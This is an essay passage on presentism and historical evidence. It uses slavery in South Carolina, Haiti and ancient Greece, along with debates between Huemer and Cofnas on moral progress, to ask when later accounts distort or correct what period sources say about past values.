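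## Whether later reinterpretation distorts or corrects the record

Talkie's users thought less of people a century ago after using it. A historian might object that they judged the 1920s by the standards of 2026. This is a form of presentism, reading present concepts or values into the past, which most historians consider a fault. Yet anyone who thinks talkie was wrong about interracial marriage is also judging 1930 from the present, and few readers would want to give up that judgement. Historians and philosophers have argued for almost a century about when a later view distorts the past and when it corrects the record that people of the time left.

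### The case against using the present as a guide

Herbert Butterfield (1931), in *The Whig Interpretation of History*, criticised historians who sided with Protestants and with the Whigs, the English party that had championed Parliament against the Crown. He wrote in the preface that they produced "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". He thought they went wrong mainly when they abridged. A general historian has to leave out most of what happened in the sixteenth century, and the easiest rule is to keep whatever resembles the present. The historian then sees a line from Martin Luther to modern liberty and mistakes it for a chain of causes, although it came from the choice of what to keep.

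Such a rule can leave out that in the 1530s Luther endorsed the death penalty for Anabaptists, members of a radical Protestant movement. A history that kept only his defiance of the Pope would misrepresent his views on religious freedom. Butterfield wanted historians studying the sixteenth century to ask why people then were so given to persecution, rather than whom to thank for religious liberty. He thought a historian's chief aim was to explain how the past was unlike the present.

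In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), Quentin Skinner argued that there are no perennial problems that philosophers in every period address. Historians of philosophy had often assumed that there are, and so expected each past author to have a view on, say, the separation of powers. Skinner proposed that a historian should not say that people meant or did something if they could never have accepted that description as correct. For example, later writers have said that Petrarch opened the Renaissance when he climbed Mont Ventoux in 1336. The climb may have that significance for them, but Petrarch could not have intended to open the Renaissance.

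A question can itself fail Skinner's test. Medieval peasants had no concept of gender equality, so any opinion of it that a chatbot attributes to them is invented. A careful answer would describe their views on related matters they did discuss, such as a wife's obedience or a widow's property.

Historians have not followed these rules strictly. Butterfield's book was required reading for most graduate students in history for about 25 years, according to the American Historical Association. But Jardine (2003) found that few mainstream historians adopted Butterfield's broad use of the word "Whig". Butterfield himself later wrote histories of England and of science that scholars consider whiggish.

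### The case for later readers

The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that nobody can read the past without presuppositions. He called these prejudices, meaning judgements made in advance, and he called everything a person can see from a given standpoint a horizon. In his account, readers cannot leave their own horizon and step into an author's. They bring a question to the text, find that the text does not fit it, revise the question, and arrive at an understanding that neither they nor the author had at the start, which Gadamer called a fusion of horizons.

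Gadamer first wrote that only distance in time could separate the presuppositions that aid understanding from those that mislead, but in a later edition he changed "only" to "often". The softer claim is easier to defend because distance can also distort the record, as it did with the story that Victorians covered piano legs out of modesty, which became less accurate over time.

Gadamer's theory is about understanding what a text means, which is a different task from estimating how many people agreed with it. A modern reader may understand an 1850 sermon better than the congregation did and still not know how many of its members believed it.

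Armitage (2023), in *In Defense of Presentism*, distinguishes five things that historians call by that name:

- telling history as progress toward the present, which was Butterfield's target
- accepting that historians can reconstruct the past only in their own minds and for present needs
- interpreting the past in categories that its inhabitants would not recognise
- studying mainly recent history
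- living in a culture in which the present crowds out past and future

He does not defend the story of progress, but he thinks historians reject too much along with it. He draws on historians of science for several forms of presentism that he finds more defensible. Historians may choose subjects because they matter now. They may use later knowledge to explain what people at the time could not, such as using genetic evidence to help identify a plague. They may also use the complexity of the past to make people question what they now take for granted. His underlying reason is ethical, since he thinks history can help people live better only if historians relate it to present concerns.

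The dispute extends beyond theory. In 2022 James Sweet, president of the American Historical Association, attacked presentism in the association's newsletter. The reaction led the association to temporarily suspend its Twitter account, as *Hiding (from the Present) in the Past* recounts.

The forms of presentism that Armitage permits are safe for some purposes and risky for others. Genetic evidence can show which bacterium caused a plague, but not what the victims believed had caused it. Choosing a subject for its present interest need not bias a historian's conclusions about it. But if thousands of historians choose in the same way, their books together will contain a great deal about the few people in 1850 who anticipated later values and little about everyone else. Butterfield's problem of selection then affects the books as a whole, and any model trained on them.

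### When the later text is better evidence

In 1860, about 57% of the people in South Carolina were enslaved. A 1740 colonial law had banned teaching enslaved people to write, and white people wrote nearly all of the text that survives from the state before the Civil War. A reader who trusted only text from the time would therefore learn mostly what the white minority thought.

The gap between archive and population that affects period-only models could be very large here. Suppose that 90% of free people and 5% of enslaved people approved of slavery, and that enslaved people produced 1% of the surviving text. These figures are invented, apart from the population shares. The text would put approval at

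0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 5 ≈ 89%

while the true figure for the whole population would be

0.43 × 90 + 0.57 × 5 ≈ 42%

A minority opinion would look like a near consensus.

In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that such gaps, which he called silences, enter history at four points: when people create sources, when archivists collect them, when historians retrieve facts to build a narrative, and when people decide in retrospect what was important. His main example was the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue overthrew slavery and founded a state. The revolution began in August 1791, though in 1790 a colonist named La Barre had assured his wife in a letter that a revolt was impossible.

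Trouillot thought that planters could not imagine enslaved Africans planning for their own freedom, so they blamed each act of resistance on one person's bad character or one master's cruelty. La Barre wrote his letter at the time and probably meant it, but it is useless as evidence of what the enslaved people around him wanted. Later writing did not automatically correct the record. Trouillot complained that well-known histories of the age of revolutions, written more than a century afterwards, barely mentioned Haiti.

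#### Interviews with formerly enslaved people

Between 1936 and 1938, the Federal Writers' Project, a government programme for unemployed writers, collected more than 2,300 accounts from formerly enslaved Americans. Although these accounts are retrospective, recorded about seventy years after emancipation, they describe values that planters' papers seldom mention. People in different states recalled meeting secretly at night to pray for freedom, with an iron pot turned upside down to catch the sound. A planter who wrote that his slaves were pious and content would not have known about these prayers.

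The interviews have the usual faults of memory and others that come from the circumstances in which they were conducted. Anyone who was ten in 1865 was over eighty by 1937, so most speakers were describing their childhood. Many were poor and hungry in the Depression, which could have made them remember plantation food as better than it was. Most of the interviewers were white Southerners, and a Black person in the segregated South had good reason to be careful about what to tell them.

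Susan Hamlin of Charleston gave two interviews in 1937. She told Jessie Butler, a white interviewer she took for a relief official, that her former owner had been a good man. She told Augustus Ladson, a Black interviewer, about whippings and mothers whose children were sold away from them.

The contrast makes the collection harder to use, but it is still useful because the likely direction of the error is known. Fear and courtesy would lead people to praise their former owners to a white interviewer, so a complaint made to one deserves more weight than a compliment. Simply counting favourable and unfavourable statements would give both the same weight.

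#### Family values in planters' ledgers

The historian Herbert Gutman used evidence that did not depend on memory: lists of the births of enslaved children, which planters kept for their own accounts. In *The Black Family in Slavery and Freedom* (1976), he reconstructed families from these lists and found many long marriages, sons named after their fathers, and few marriages between first cousins, although planters often married their own cousins. The lists therefore preserve norms that enslaved people had developed themselves and that the planters mostly failed to notice.

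Gutman's book was written much longer after the events than Ulrich Phillips's *American Negro Slavery* (1918), which also used plantation records. Phillips accepted the planters' view of themselves and portrayed the plantation as a kind of school. His book was less accurate than Gutman's, so being closer in time doesn't guarantee a better account. Whose point of view each historian took from the documents mattered more.

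### Whether people lacked a value or failed to apply it

Even a correct count of the slaveholders who approved of slavery would not show why they approved. They might have had no value that condemned it, or had one and not applied it to slavery.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that judging distant societies is always useful, a view he called the relativism of distance. He considered another way of life a "real option" if people could adopt it now without deceiving themselves or losing their grip on reality. Nobody today could live as a Bronze Age chief, so Williams thought there was little point in calling the chief's outlook right or wrong, though he allowed that judgements of justice might be an exception. Gray (2024) explains in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment* that this view still permits judgements of contemporary societies and of the recent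 past.

Miranda Fricker, in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams's Relativism of Distance*, finds Williams's view unconvincing and perhaps incoherent. She defends a relativism that applies only to blame. She argues that it is inappropriate to blame people who did wrong because they lived by the moral thinking of their day, but that what they did was still wrong. In some of these cases, she thinks a fitting response is what she calls moral-epistemic disappointment. Gray defends Williams with a new interpretation of what he meant by an "outlook".

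Michele Moody-Adams, another philosopher, is much less willing to excuse people because of their culture. In a 1994 article, she argued that what looks like cultural ignorance is often affected ignorance, "a choice not to know something that is morally important" and easy to find out. Slaveholders had plenty of evidence that the people they enslaved did not want to be slaves, since some of those people kept running away. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright attributed the escapes to a disease he called drapetomania. Such a contrived explanation suggests that the obvious one, that enslaved people wanted to be free, was available but unwelcome.

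In his reply, *Culture and Responsibility*, Paul Benson argues that Aristotle, who defended slavery, need not have refused to examine the question, because his aristocratic life may have kept him from good evidence of how well enslaved people could reason. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* (2017) agrees with Moody-Adams that widespread ignorance can be blameworthy, but denies that it usually results from a deliberate wrong choice.

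For Atlantic slavery, there is good evidence that people had relevant values and failed to apply them. *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* (Jorati, 2025) notes that opponents of slavery drew on natural law, Christian theology and common-sense principles, among other things. Authors who want to persuade usually start from premises their readers accept, so these ideas were probably familiar to many supporters of slavery too. As early as 1688, Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, objected to slavery by arguing that people should treat others as they would like to be treated, a rule that Christian slaveholders also professed.

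Ancient Greece is a harder case. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Williams argued that most Greeks saw enslavement as a terrible misfortune but considered slavery necessary, so they hardly asked whether it was just. If he was right, they had a concept of justice but thought it did not apply to slavery.

Each explanation makes a different statement about slaveholders false:

| Why they accepted slavery | What it would be wrong to say about them |
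|---|---|
| They had no value that condemned it | They knew it was wrong |
| They thought it was necessary | They thought it was just |
| They chose not to know | They could not have known better |
| Their way of life hid the evidence | They refused to look |

A poll on whether slavery should continue could produce the same distribution of answers in all four cases, so a model could match the poll exactly and still misdescribe the slaveholders' values. Distinguishing the cases would require other questions, such as whether slaveholders would have considered their own enslavement unjust, or how they explained enslaved people running away.

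A slaveholder would hardly have accepted "he chose not to know" as a correct description of himself, so the description would fail Skinner's test. If historians applied the test strictly, they could never attribute self-deception to anyone who sincerely denied it. The test is useful for establishing what people meant but too strict for explaining why they believed it.

### Moral trends as evidence of moral truth

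In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer (2016) argues that the history of values is evidence about which values are correct. He defends moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths and that people can know some of them. He thinks these truths are broadly liberal and include the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion.

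Over the past few centuries, societies around the world have turned against slavery, torture, conquest and denying women the vote. Huemer finds it hard to see this as a coincidence, because the changes fit one coherent outlook, have continued in the same direction for centuries, and have affected nearly every country. Biological evolution is far too slow to explain them. Racial segregation, for example, lost its respectability in the United States within a few decades. Separate economic causes might explain each reform, but then it would be a coincidence that the reforms all went in the same direction.

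Huemer's own explanation is that people have a limited ability to recognise moral truths, and that in each generation a few see slightly further than their neighbours. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheism. Once people had accepted his position, later reformers could extend it to atheists. Huemer does not think that injustice physically causes reform. He explains the abolition of slavery as a probable inference:

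1. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. People would therefore probably come to regard it as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they generally regard as seriously unjust.
5. They would therefore probably abolish slavery.

Most critics would accept the second and fourth steps, at least as ordinary moral and historical claims. They dispute the first step, which they think Huemer can establish only if no other explanation of the trend is as good.

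In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) attributes the recent trend in moral values to self-interest and empathy, neither of which, he argues, has to track moral truth. Most people dislike being dominated, so they demand better treatment whenever they have enough power, and one group's success encourages others to do the same. As societies become safer and richer, people also become more sensitive to violence and more likely to feel empathy for others. Cofnas adds that nomadic foragers do not allow one man to give orders to another, so the trend is partly a return to older norms.

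The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Testing Moral Progress* that rising wealth fits the changes in values better than the gradual discovery of moral truth does. Huemer had objected that rich aristocrats in the past were not liberal. Hanson would answer that a society's wealth can have different effects from a person's wealth. For example, rich societies have much lower fertility than poor ones, even when rich and poor people within a society have similar numbers of children.

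Other critics accept that values have converged or improved but deny that this shows moral realism is true. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that moral views may converge through causes unrelated to good reasoning, so realists need separate evidence that they converged for the right reasons. Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* defends the idea of moral progress and attributes such progress to cultural evolution.

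### How far the argument depends on the record

Some of Huemer's evidence does not depend on later accounts of what people thought. Archaeologists can find wounds on skeletons, and historians can look up when a country abolished slavery. Huemer also cites estimates that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. But these are facts about behaviour and law, which can change without a matching change in values. Better policing can reduce murder. Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder in Britain in 1965, although polls showed most people wanted to keep it.

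Huemer's direct evidence of past attitudes to war is much weaker. It includes three quotations from famous authors, none of which shows how many people agreed. The line from Friedrich Nietzsche is spoken by Zarathustra, a character in a book. The one from Émile Zola comes second-hand from a history of the origins of the First World War, and a manuscript of Huemer's paper dates it to 1959, although Zola died in 1902.

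Butterfield's objection also applies to the list of issues. Huemer finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberalism. But slavery, torture and women's suffrage come to mind because people now approve of how attitudes to them changed, and a list chosen this way will tend to show progress. Even slavery does not fit a trend lasting millennia. It had largely disappeared from north-western Europe by the late Middle Ages, and Europeans and their descendants then shipped about 12.5 million Africans across the Atlantic. A fairer test would start with the questions people argued about in 1700, then check which way opinion moved on each.

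Gaps in the archive could also exaggerate the change in values. In the South Carolina example, suppose that 1% of people approve of slavery today. The surviving text would show a fall of 88 points since 1860, but approval in the population would have fallen by only about 41. Much of the apparent change in values would be a change in who could write. This favours Cofnas's view that oppressed people always wanted their dignity recognised and later gained the power to insist on it.

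However, objecting to one's own enslavement is different from objecting to slavery. Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian Revolution, had owned at least one slave after gaining his freedom. Cofnas's evidence is also a problem, because he infers the equality of prehistoric foragers mainly from groups that anthropologists studied in the twentieth century.

Surveys provide a better check for recent decades, and those that Daryani and colleagues used show most countries moving in a broadly liberal direction, with some reversals. The case for a liberal trend in law over the past 250 years is also strong. It is much less certain how far attitudes changed among people who left no writing, or whether the trend goes back millennia, as Huemer claims.

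Even a perfect record would not settle the argument about moral realism. Huemer and Cofnas agree that many societies have become more liberal but disagree about why. Better evidence could help show whether reform came first from people with unusual moral insight or from people demanding better treatment for themselves. But a realist could accept the second answer and still hold that those people were right that they deserved it.

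### What a later text can be evidence for

Suppose a historian wrote in 2015 that slavery was a grave injustice, that enslaved couples in South Carolina considered themselves married although the law did not, and that many white South Carolinians were privately uneasy about slavery.

The sentence about injustice is a moral claim, and its late date is no reason to doubt it. The historian could consider testimony and arguments that most planters ignored, so the sentence may be better evidence about what was right than anything the planters wrote. But it is not evidence of how many people in 1850 agreed with it.

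The sentence about marriage recovers a value that the people who held it had little chance to record. It is as reliable as the sources behind it, such as interviews and birth lists. A reader who rejected it because it was written later would be left with the planters' version.

The sentence about private unease needs the most caution. A historian who finds slavery appalling may struggle to believe that ordinary people did not, and a descendant of slaveholders may prefer to think that their ancestors had doubts. Letters and diaries from the time could support the claim, but the fact that slavery was wrong is not evidence that people felt uneasy about it. Retrospective text can therefore be good evidence of what was right, or of whose values went unrecorded, and still be poor evidence of what most people believed at the time. A model that inferred widespread unease from the injustice of slavery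 would misrepresent what people believed in 1850, even though it was right that slavery was unjust.
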